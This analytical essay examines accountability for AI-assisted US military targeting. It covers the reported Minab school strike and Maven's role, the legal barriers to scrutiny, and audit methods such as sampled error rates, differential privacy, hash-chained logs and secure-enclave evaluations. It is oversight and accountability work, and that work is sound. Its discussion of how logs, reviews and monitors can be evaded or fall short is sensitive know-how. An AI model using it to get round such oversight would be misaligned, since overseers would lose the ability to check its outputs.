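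The inspectors gathered their evidence between October 2024 and September 2025 and published it ten weeks into the war against Iran, so they could not assess how the cuts had affected the war. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day the findings became news, the US commander in charge of the war said the United States had no way to corroborate some reports of strikes.

An inspector general can recommend changes but can't order them. The inspectors asked for a plan to ensure the department complied with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that it already complied, because it had named a responsible official and the civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and they left the recommendation open.

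The findings did give legislators something specific to use. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The Intercept reports that ten Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth a letter in July echoing the inspectors' concerns. The Department of War OIG's project list (2026) shows that the office announced an evaluation of US Southern Command's targeting cycle on 11 May, two days before the civilian-harm evaluation came out. The Southern Command evaluation could in principle cover the software involved.

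### Suing over a secret system

Any surviving relatives of the family in the yard probably couldn't sue the US government for negligence. The statute that allows such claims excludes those that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. A case could more easily begin in the United States, for instance if a targeting tool misidentified an aircraft during a test and a civilian engineer died. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

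The Supreme Court set out how the privilege works in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The secretary of the Air Force formally claimed the privilege. Such a claim must come from the head of the department, who must first consider the matter personally. The Air Force offered to let the survivors testify about anything that wasn't secret.

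The trial judge asked to read the documents in private before ruling on the claim. The government refused, so he treated negligence as established and awarded the widows damages. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. It held that a judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, and should look harder at the claim when the other side badly needs the evidence. But if the circumstances already show such a danger, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the documents, even in private. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need for the evidence is great enough to overcome the privilege. The widows settled for about a quarter less than the trial judge had awarded.

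The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified accident report in 2000. It described an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force should have fitted but hadn't, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005 because the Air Force's original claim could be read as protecting information about the bomber as well as the equipment. That reading is possible, but the widows had still lost access to the best evidence of negligence, which no judge had read.

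A replay record would be harder to obtain than that accident report, because it might contain intercepted calls, and the government would often be justified in claiming privilege over those. A judge can exclude the calls and let the case continue, but may dismiss it if the government can't defend itself without secret evidence. Even with the record, the engineer's family would have to show that the software contributed to the death, and for that they would need to run the model or at least know its error rates. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people bringing it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. A bereaved family can prove that someone died, but might find it just as hard to prove that software played any part in the death.

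### An unclassified doctrine that nobody can read

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a US agency, even if they have suffered no harm. The first of its nine exemptions covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, but judges usually decide based on the agency's sworn statements, and the agency may use the mosaic argument to withhold facts that look harmless. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Another exemption protects a supplier's confidential commercial information, so a request for test results on a commercial model could fail even if the results are not classified.

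The Pentagon hasn't published the joint targeting doctrine that US officials revised in April 2026, even though it isn't classified and so doesn't qualify for the first exemption. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, earlier editions appeared online, some after freedom of information requests, but the public can now read only the outdated 2018 version.

Bloomberg's reporters saw the new edition, which has a chapter on the future of targeting. It says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

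An enemy would probably gain little from these passages. They reveal no detector's weaknesses or site's coordinates, and the case for keeping rules on the use of AI secret is weak. Other parts of the doctrine may describe procedures that an enemy could exploit, but officials could black those out. The public has more to gain, because readers could compare the full text with the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop. For now, the public depends on what Bloomberg chose to quote from a document that somebody let its reporters see.

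### European exclusions and Dutch reviewers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the rules for its civilian business, so some documentation may exist, but the Act gives nobody a right to examine how the army uses the model. EU legislators made this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because they considered international law a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. International law limits whom an army may attack but, as with Article 36 reviews, gives the public few rights to information.

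The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence completely. States also needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that uses a language model to summarise intercepts would fall under that condition, while an air force that uses the same model to rank targets would fall outside the treaty.

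Specialist reviewers can do more than these laws. In the Netherlands, an independent committee, the CTIVD, oversees the civilian and military intelligence services. Its staff can search the services' systems and question their employees, whereas the Pentagon's inspectors couldn't watch a committee meeting. The CTIVD publishes its findings and keeps the secret parts in a classified annex. In 2016 it published a review of the military intelligence service's contributions to targeting, which suggests that an outside body can report on this subject without revealing the targets.

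But the CTIVD's authority covers intelligence services, not the armed forces as a whole. It could examine an intercepted call about the yard and check whether the service had passed it on lawfully. If air force planners then put the call into a program that ranked the yard 14th, the ranking would probably be outside the CTIVD's remit. Most of its findings on lawfulness are also advisory, though a minister who ignores them has to explain why to parliament.

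### Deeks's proposals and Patel's objections

Deeks wants to strengthen institutions like these. In her article for Just Security, she proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI through a framework statute modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each covert operation and keep the intelligence committees informed. In the lecture Handrinos describes, Deeks suggested that the president should likewise sign off on high-risk uses of AI. If Congress can't agree on such a statute, she would settle for regular reports like those it gets on offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and a process for several agencies to review high-risk tools before use. She favours procedures partly because legislators find it easier to agree on them than on substantive limits.

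Patel writes that Deeks's book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, an independent expert board with access to classified information, and "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI. Patel supports much of this but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve and a committee can examine, whereas software that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs it needs to hear about, and members and their staff may lack the expertise to understand what they receive.

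Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. If the Pentagon had sent Congress a notice for each target, reading them at 15 minutes each would have taken 3,250 hours, or about eight weeks for ten staff members. Having the president approve each target would be even less practical. The president could feasibly approve a whole system, but Congress would learn little from that about how officers used it.

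One way to meet Patel's objection would be to require officials to notify Congress only when a strike killed civilians and software had helped select the target. Congress would receive far fewer notices, each about a distinct event. But officials can report only the deaths they know about, and the inspector general found that the Pentagon had stopped funding the database meant to record them. The rule would also miss cases where software wrongly left a launcher off the list.

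Patel also worries that "radical transparency" could produce boilerplate. She sees a better precedent in the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's important opinions for declassification, and the public learned from the redacted versions how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel concludes that the government can probably release more about national security AI than people assume. She seems right about legal rules and compliance failures, but a court opinion on surveillance is a poor guide to whether the Pentagon could safely publish an unrepaired weakness in a detector.

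The expert board would depend on its members keeping their jobs. Deeks suggests a possible model, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for agencies' internal overseers and let them report directly to its committees. Colby's reply to the inspectors supports a staffing minimum, because he could claim that the civilian protection centre met its legal requirement simply by still having full-time staff.

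### The case for command responsibility

The executive responds to most of these proposals by saying that commanders are already responsible. NDTV reports that the unpublished doctrine makes them responsible for the effects of an attack and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. A commander who breaks that law can face a court martial. Military lawyers can see the evidence before a strike, while a judge may see part of it years later or not at all. Internal investigators can read the intercepts without greatly increasing the number of people who might leak them. The president and the defence secretary also answer to voters and to Congress for how the armed forces behave. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that the department already complied with federal law on civilian harm.

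This is a good argument for leaving decisions about targets to commanders, since a congressional committee couldn't run a campaign, but a weaker one against outside review afterwards. Without accusing officials of bad faith, Deeks argues that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, and that people with different aims can correct for this. Command responsibility tends to depend on what the commander knew or should have known. A commander who read "no sign of civilian use" and had no reason to doubt it may have acted reasonably, and so may the analyst who trusted the software and the tester who approved it. An inquiry could then clear all three without finding out why the model wrote those words.

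Internal reviewers might still find the cause if they had the records, the skills and enough time. But The Intercept reports that Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers, and the inspector general found that many of the people who worked on civilian harm were gone. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combat commands told the inspectors that eliminating this work would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

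## The Minab school strike and the dispute over what AI contributed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Central Command, which ran the US campaign, was using Maven to prepare its strikes, and several groups of staff had reportedly reviewed the target. The Pentagon has been investigating the strike since March. By late November it had published none of its findings, so nearly everything the public knows about the software's role comes from anonymous officials.

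### The strike

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. It also counts at least 95 wounded. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Tehran had earlier claimed more than 175 dead, according to Reuters' *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026). The two lowest totals, 156 and 157, are better supported because they rest on lists of named people.

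President Trump first blamed Iran, then suggested that another country could have fired the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Experts had found parts consistent with a Tomahawk among fragments that Iranian state media displayed, though TIME (2026) couldn't verify where the fragments came from. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Six days later The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had determined that the United States was responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. In its official statement, according to Airwars, the US said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

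A UN fact-finding mission went further on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission says that planners knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Its conclusion about the point of impact doesn't mean that planners knew they were attacking a school.

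The White House and the State Department rejected the report, whose standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than a criminal conviction requires. But satellite images support its conclusion about the point of impact. They show at least seven explosions, including the one at the school, along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The pattern looks more like a series of planned aim points than a stray missile. If so, the missiles worked as intended and the mistake was already in the target file.

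### From an old database entry to a target

The fullest account of that mistake comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Its sources were more than two dozen current and former US officials, all anonymous, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Other news organisations have summarised the investigation, but their summaries don't independently confirm it.

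| Step | What is reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old classification | The main US intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials, though public satellite images confirm that the site had changed |
| Stranded correction | Analysts noted the changes in 2019, in a system with no connection to that database | Anonymous officials |
| Compressed preparation | Staff assessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in a matter of days | Anonymous officials |
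| Maven | The system combined information about the site and helped to rank it | Anonymous accounts, with no published log for this site |
| Human reviews | Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders stayed confident that the site was military | Anonymous officials |
| Civilian-harm team | Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site | Anonymous officials, though the inspector general officially found staff losses across the department |
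| Shared false premise as the reason the reviews failed | Each group relied on the same wrong classification | Inference from the officials' accounts |

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website. All of this was available without secret intelligence, so outsiders can be confident about what a fresh check could have found, even without knowing what US staff looked at.

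According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures that didn't show the school. That is hard to explain, because the walls and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The pictures may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show the markings, or they may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school. These possibilities point to different failures, and investigators could probably tell them apart by checking the date and resolution of one file.

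The most troubling part of the account is that analysts had noted the changes in 2019, almost seven years before the attack, but the main database kept the old classification. A program that read only that database couldn't have picked up the correction, however good it was. The officials' accounts don't establish whether Maven could also read the other system.

The UN mission's findings only partly fit this story. According to The Straits Times, the mission says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. If that is right, the old classification may have made a new but false report seem believable. Or planners may have chosen the building mainly because of the commander, in which case the old classification matters less than Bloomberg's sources suggest. The mission also gives outdated intelligence as the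 most likely explanation, but the passage that Anzalone (2026) quotes in *UN Report* attributes this view to civil society organisations, so it is an inference by outsiders that agrees with the leaks.

The number of human reviews seems reassuring until one asks what each reviewer looked at. Suppose $k$ people review a target, and each has a chance $m$ of missing a false classification when checking it independently. Suppose also that there is a chance $c$ that they all rely on the same database entry, in which case nobody notices. The chance that the error survives is

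$$P = c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

If five reviewers each miss half of such errors and share no source, only 3% of the errors get past all of them. If $c$ is 80%, 81% get past them, and doubling the reviewers to ten only lowers this to 80%. Keeping five reviewers and halving $c$ lowers it to 42%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one person with a recent photograph could be more useful than several more reviewers who rely on the same source.

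A civilian-harm team might have caught the error, since its job is to look for civilians rather than confirm a military label. But ten people with 1,000 targets would have had 100 each to review in a matter of days. Cutting the team removed a chance to catch the error, though a full team might still have missed it. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the failure, because comparing a site with a recent commercial image could take minutes. Reviewers who were already confident had little reason to make that comparison.

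Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes to CNN a claim that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the claim, and CNN's sources were not public officials speaking on the record. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, also relaying CNN, reports that the US military delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. If commanders did bypass the warnings, they appear to have knowingly accepted old intelligence.

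### What Maven contributed

On one account, Maven hardly matters because people failed to update a database, other people trusted it, and the software passed along what it received. A similar failure happened without AI in May 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the databases used to check the target didn't have the embassy's correct location and that the review process had missed the error.

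Bloomberg's sources give the software a larger role. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This would be an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. The West Point experiment couldn't detect errors of this kind.

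Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is plausible, since the government maintains its own intelligence databases. But the lack of evidence against its software carries less weight because the evidence is secret, and the public would have seen just as little if Maven had ranked the school high and hidden the age of the imagery.

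Palantir's reply and the officials' account could both be true, because staff may have expected a check that the company never offered. The main question would then be why they expected it. The screen may have shown a label with no date or indication of uncertainty, a trainer may have said that the system would catch conflicts, or staff may have assumed it would because Maven drew on so many sources. Palantir would bear some responsibility if it had encouraged the belief, and the Pentagon would bear most of it if commanders had been told the limits and ignored them. The reported database warnings complicate both accounts. If old intelligence was flagged, investigators need to know whether Maven displayed the flag or whether it remained only in the database.

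Bloomberg cited a source who said that, after the strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. This suggests that such a check was feasible and that somebody wanted it, but it doesn't show that the earlier software was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

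Maven could also have contributed to the strike without making any mistake. Without it, staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days. They might then have struck fewer sites on the first day and left the school for later, when somebody might have looked at it again. This depends on where the school stood in the ranking and on what commanders would have done with a slower system, and neither is public. Staff could have used the same speed to check each site against recent images. The New Indian Express reports that Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has defended the use of AI by saying that it processes data quickly while humans decide what to attack. That may well be true of Minab, but it leaves open whether the humans had what they needed to decide well.

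None of these accounts describes a judgement about the school generated by a language model. The Washington Post's sources had said that Claude was in use within Maven during the campaign, but no one has published any text that a language model wrote about the site, or shown that such text existed. "Over-reliance on AI" could refer entirely to a map that combined old records without using a language model. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that commanders shouldn't base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations, but according to the officials, the school was bombed even though commanders had not done so.

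### The records that could settle the dispute

An auditor could settle much of this with a replay record. The best test would rerun the original case on the version of Maven used in February, with the data it had then, to see whether the system proposed the school, how it ranked it and what it displayed about the age of the evidence. The auditor would then add the note from 2019 and run the case again. If the school dropped off the list or gained a warning, the missing connection between databases was probably decisive. If nothing changed, the software couldn't use a correction it had been given, and Palantir's defence would look weaker.

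Running the case through the current version would mislead an auditor, because the new tools might flag the school when the old ones couldn't. There is no public record of whether Central Command or Palantir kept the earlier version. Without it, the auditor would have to rely on logs and interviews.

The holders and the risks in this table are inferences from how such systems usually work.

| Record | What it could settle | Likely holder | Risk of publishing it |
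|---|---|---|---|
| The site's database entry and its edit history | When somebody last checked the classification | Intelligence agencies | Low for this site, high for the whole database |
| The 2019 note and a list of who could read it | Whether reviewers or Maven could have seen the correction | Intelligence agencies | Low once the systems are connected |
| The report about a commander, if there was one | Whether the old classification was the main reason for the strike | Intelligence agencies | High if it reveals a source |
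| Maven's logs and the screens users saw | Whether the system ranked the site or displayed a warning | Central Command, possibly Palantir | Moderate, because they may include other targets |
| Contracts, manuals and training material | Whether anyone promised that Maven would catch old data | The Pentagon and Palantir | Mostly low |
| Approvals, with times | How long each review took and who overrode a warning | Central Command | Low if junior staff's names are removed |

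Interviews can fill some gaps, and investigators have questioned service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post. But an officer who now knows that the building was a school may honestly misremember how certain the target's classification looked on the screen. A saved copy of the screen would be better evidence, and it might also protect the officer if it showed that the software had presented an old classification as current.

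### Requests for the findings

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told Associated Press (2026). KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages by 19 June. Jeremy Scahill, one of the reporters who reconstructed the attack for Drop Site News, recalled in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that Trump was irritated when a reporter asked about it at the G7. According to Scahill, Trump said he could put out a report the next day if he needed to.

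In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). It is unclear whether the restriction ever took effect, but it had not led to a public report by late November. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week, but that deadline passed without a public report. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian casualties in Iran, including those in Minab.

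A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The article, which The Straits Times carried as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, cites officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. It also says nobody had made a final decision on timing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the investigation was still going on.

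That disagreement matters for the law Congress was drafting. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, so officials could delay the report by continuing to call an almost finished investigation unfinished. A fixed deadline, with an interim report if the work wasn't finished, would be harder to avoid. The House clause also wouldn't require the Pentagon to make the report public. The Senate's draft would go further by seeking to compel the release of this report and others on civilian harm.

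Legislators also had trouble investigating in person. A memo of 3 March required Hegseth's personal approval for any Pentagon support of congressional trips to Central Command's region. The Pentagon refused requests from Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, according to a 72news.ru account of The Atlantic's reporting. The same account, dated 22 November, says the Pentagon still hadn't named the causes of the strike. Visiting a base might have let a senator question the people who used Maven, though it wouldn't have explained a database entry.

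Some delay is defensible because investigators need time to reconstruct how software behaved, and publishing interviews early could prejudice disciplinary cases. But Tenet publicly explained the Belgrade bombing to Congress within eleven weeks, and it is hard to see why an election would make the Minab findings safer to release.

### What Iran could learn

Trump was considering new strikes on Iran in November, so parts of the target file could still help an enemy. Iran could use a list of other sites, or the resolution of a secret satellite, to decide what to move. If the United States did have a report about a commander's whereabouts, its wording might identify the person or the intercepted phone that supplied it. Only reviewers with security clearance should see those details.

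Iran already knows what the building was and who died there. It would gain little from learning when the Americans last reviewed the site's classification, how many people approved the strike, or how many staff were left to look for civilians. Publishing those facts would mainly help establish who was responsible. Publishing what Palantir and the Pentagon had told users about Maven's ability to catch outdated data would do the same, as long as it didn't reveal unfixed faults.

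The unconnected databases are a harder case. If analysts' corrections still don't reach the targeting database, Iran could guess that US records of converted buildings are years out of date, and put soldiers in a place the Americans list as harmless. But Bloomberg has already reported the weakness, so official confirmation would only make Iran somewhat more certain of it. The Pentagon could also wait to publish that part until it has connected the systems.

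After US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, Central Command published a redacted report the following April that gave its findings on responsibility but withheld sensitive details. The Minab report may contain more about software and intelligence databases, which would mean heavier redactions, but the Kunduz precedent makes it difficult to argue that such reports must stay entirely secret.

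### One strike among thousands

The Minab strike can show how an error passed through a particular targeting chain, but one case can't establish how often such errors happen. The error rate was 0.1% if the school was the only misidentified site among the first day's 1,000 targets, and about 3% if there were 30 others that nobody investigated. Outsiders examined Minab because more than a hundred children died there. The same error at an empty warehouse would probably have been recorded as a successful strike.

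The case also can't show whether Maven made misidentification more or less common. That would require comparing its targets with ones that staff prepared without it, from intelligence of the same age and under the same pressure. Maven may have helped reviewers remove other schools from the list, and those corrections would not appear in casualty counts. Or it may have passed many more outdated entries to commanders than a slower process would have.

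As a narrower check, the Pentagon could record, for each of the 1,000 targets, how old the newest image was when commanders approved the strike and whether an analyst had entered a correction in a system that the targeting database couldn't read. This wouldn't require visiting any of the sites, and auditors could publish the totals without naming a target. If Minab was the only site with such a correction, the failure was probably unusual, but 200 such sites would be reason to worry about many buildings besides the school.

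## Ways to check a secret system without revealing it

Somebody would have to check 1,000 secret files to count how many of the first day's targets in Iran had out-of-date images, and the public would have to believe the total the Pentagon published. Governments usually handle this by deciding who may read the files and how much they may disclose. Cryptography and special hardware can also help, mainly by proving that nobody has altered a log or swapped one model for another.

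### Reviewers, reports and release dates

A cleared reviewer with full access can check more than any technical method allows, and the enemy learns nothing unless the reviewer leaks information. The unit gives the reviewer the replay record (the inputs, model version and human actions behind an output), the intelligence itself and a working copy of the model. In the yard case, the reviewer could open the thermal image missing from the brief, ask the analyst why nobody looked at it, and rerun the brief with the image included.

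Such reviews are slow. If each target takes two people three days, a team of ten can review about 370 a year, only slightly more than the number US forces struck on an average day early in the Iran campaign. The reviewers can therefore check only a sample, and they should choose it themselves, because the unit under review could pick its best cases.

The public can't check the reviewer, though, so a reviewer who reports that everything was in order is asking for much the same trust as the commander did. Reviewers can also lose their access or their jobs, and the expert board that Deeks proposes would run that risk. It would help if reviewers published facts about their access that would be of little use to an enemy, such as how many files they asked for, how many requests officials refused and who chose the cases.

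Reviewers can say more if they write several versions of the same report. For the yard, the versions might look like this:

| Reader | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| The public | The deaths, the false statement about civilian use, the verdict on the commander's conduct, and the fact that engineers are repairing a fault |
| Legislators | All of that, plus the type of fault, how many other briefs it affected and who had been warned |
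| Operators in other units | A description of the fault and how to work around it, without the details of the strike |
| Cleared reviewers and engineers | The full record, including the intercepted call and the images |

Tiered reports take extra work because officials have to check each version for secrets and also check what a reader could learn by comparing versions. The reports mostly fail by leaving things out. For example, officials might truthfully write in the public version that "intelligence was incomplete", but write in the full version that the army had a thermal image that nobody opened. Someone who has read the full version should therefore certify that the public one doesn't mislead readers about who was responsible.

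Delayed release works for information that is sensitive only for a time, such as the technical cause of an error that engineers have since repaired. But officials could stall by calling the repair unfinished, as they could with the Minab inquiry, so the agreement needs a deadline. The report could come out after the repair or after 12 months, whichever is earlier, unless an outside reviewer agrees to an extension. Even then, voters and legislators may have to make their decisions before they learn what happened.

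### An error rate without a target

Suppose a command's software labels 2,600 sites "likely military" in six months. Reviewers with security clearance pick 400 of them at random, including sites that nobody struck, and find out what was there. The command then publishes one sentence: "Reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen sites that the software had labelled likely military between January and June, and 48 were not military."

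A reader can calculate an error rate of 12%, plus or minus about three points. Judgements the software labelled "likely" were right 88% of the time, so it was underconfident by the standards of Directive 203, which defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. The sentence contains no location, sensor or date of a sighting. The command could similarly publish a Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities were from the outcomes.

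Establishing what was at 400 sites is expensive, and some cases will stay unresolved. If reviewers found 48 errors but couldn't settle another 60 cases, the sample's true error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Leaving the 60 out of the published sentence would make the error rate look more certain than it is.

A total like this is hard for an enemy to exploit, but people will reasonably ask for a breakdown, and the figures for small groups can reveal secrets.

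| District | Sites checked | Not military |
|---|---|---|
| North | 231 | 29 |
| Coast | 168 | 18 |
| Island | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 48 |

If the enemy has put a single decoy launcher on the island and nothing else there looks military, it can infer from the third row that the software flagged the decoy and that reviewers later recognised it as fake. It might then move the decoy or try to work out which sensor exposed it. Deleting the row doesn't help if the total remains, because 400 − 231 − 168 is still 1. The command would have to combine the island's figures with the coast's.

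Frequent updates leak information in the same way. If the running total goes from 48 errors in 400 sites to 49 in 401 during a week when drones were circling one yard, the enemy can guess which site the command added. Publishing only twice a year, and never for a group of fewer than, say, 20 sites, removes most of this risk.

Statisticians can also add random noise to the figures. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a published result may depend on any one record:

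$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two versions of the records that differ in one site, $M$ is the procedure that produces the published figure, and $S$ is any set of possible figures. A small $\varepsilon$ means the figure would have been almost as likely if that site had turned out differently. The command can meet this standard for a count of errors by adding to the count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$.

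With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise typically changes the count by about three errors in either direction. That shifts a 12% error rate by about 0.7 points, much less than the sampling margin. An enemy who thought there was a 50% chance that reviewers had counted a particular decoy as an error could raise that estimate to 62% at most. On the island, the published count might be −2 or 4, so nobody could learn anything from it.

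The protection weakens with each release. If the command publishes ten separately noised figures that all include the same site, the limit of 62% rises to 99%. Noise is also unsuitable for a count of the dead, because families and journalists can check the count themselves and because randomly altering it would be grotesque.

Published totals can't explain any single strike, and they are only as accurate as the sampling. They also have to leave out error rates for particular conditions, such as snow. Those rates belong in the versions for operators and cleared reviewers.

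### A hash of each day's log

Reviewers who arrive months after a strike depend on the unit's own log. A cryptographic hash of the log lets them detect changes made after the hash was computed. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a very different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

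At the end of each day $d$, the unit calculates

$$h_d = H(h_{d-1}\,\|\,s_d\,\|\,L_d)$$

and publishes $h_d$. $H$ is the hash function, $L_d$ is the day's log, $h_{d-1}$ is the previous day's hash, and the bars mean that the unit joins the pieces end to end. The secret random number $s_d$ stops an enemy from guessing a short log, such as "212 sites ranked, 9 approved", and hashing its guesses until one matches. Including the previous hash ties the days together in order.

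Six months later, an inspector asks for a day's log and its random number, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published characters. If a captain has changed an approval time from 14.09 to 13.49, the two won't match. The inspector then knows that someone altered the log, though not which entry or who did it. The public has seen only 64 characters a day, which reveal nothing about the targets.

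The unit can also let an inspector check one entry without seeing the others. It hashes each entry with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. For a day with 1,024 entries, the inspector needs only the entry about the yard, its random number and ten other hashes to recalculate the published hash. This could be useful when the other 1,023 entries contain intelligence the inspector has no reason to read.

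This method requires almost nothing beyond storage, and it would also make delayed reports easier to trust. Officials could publish the hash of a finished report immediately and the report itself a year later, and readers could confirm that nobody had changed it in between.

But a matching hash proves only that the log hasn't changed since the unit hashed it. The hash will still match if the log contains a lie or omits a strike approval that an officer gave by telephone. At Minab, daily hashes of the target database could have proved that nobody changed the school's entry after the strike, but the entry would still have described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

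Inspectors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with records that other people keep. If the bomb store issued 340 weapons and the log contains approvals for 331, the other nine need to be explained. Inspectors can also ask for a hash of each entry within seconds, instead of one hash at midnight, which leaves the unit less time to alter entries. The unit could still destroy the log, so someone outside the unit should hold an encrypted copy. Inspectors have to check the photographs, talk to witnesses or examine the building to find out whether an entry is true.

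Who keeps the log also matters. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) want the state to own it, because an army that relies on a supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused or changed an output. Their log would record the model and version, prompts, triggered rules, human interventions and the outcome of the action. The proposal is conceptual, and they withhold some of the design as a trade secret. State ownership would protect the record from the supplier but not from the unit under investigation, which also belongs to the state.

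### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave lets a military tester with classified briefs and a supplier with secret weights run a test without either seeing the other's material. The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside. In a step called attestation, both sides check that this matches the hash of the software they agreed on, and only then send in the weights and the briefs. They receive the agreed result, such as an error rate, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

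Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first such test to combine one organisation's frontier-class proprietary model with another's closed benchmark. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an NVIDIA H100 chip. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before, and covered hazards such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own private prompts.

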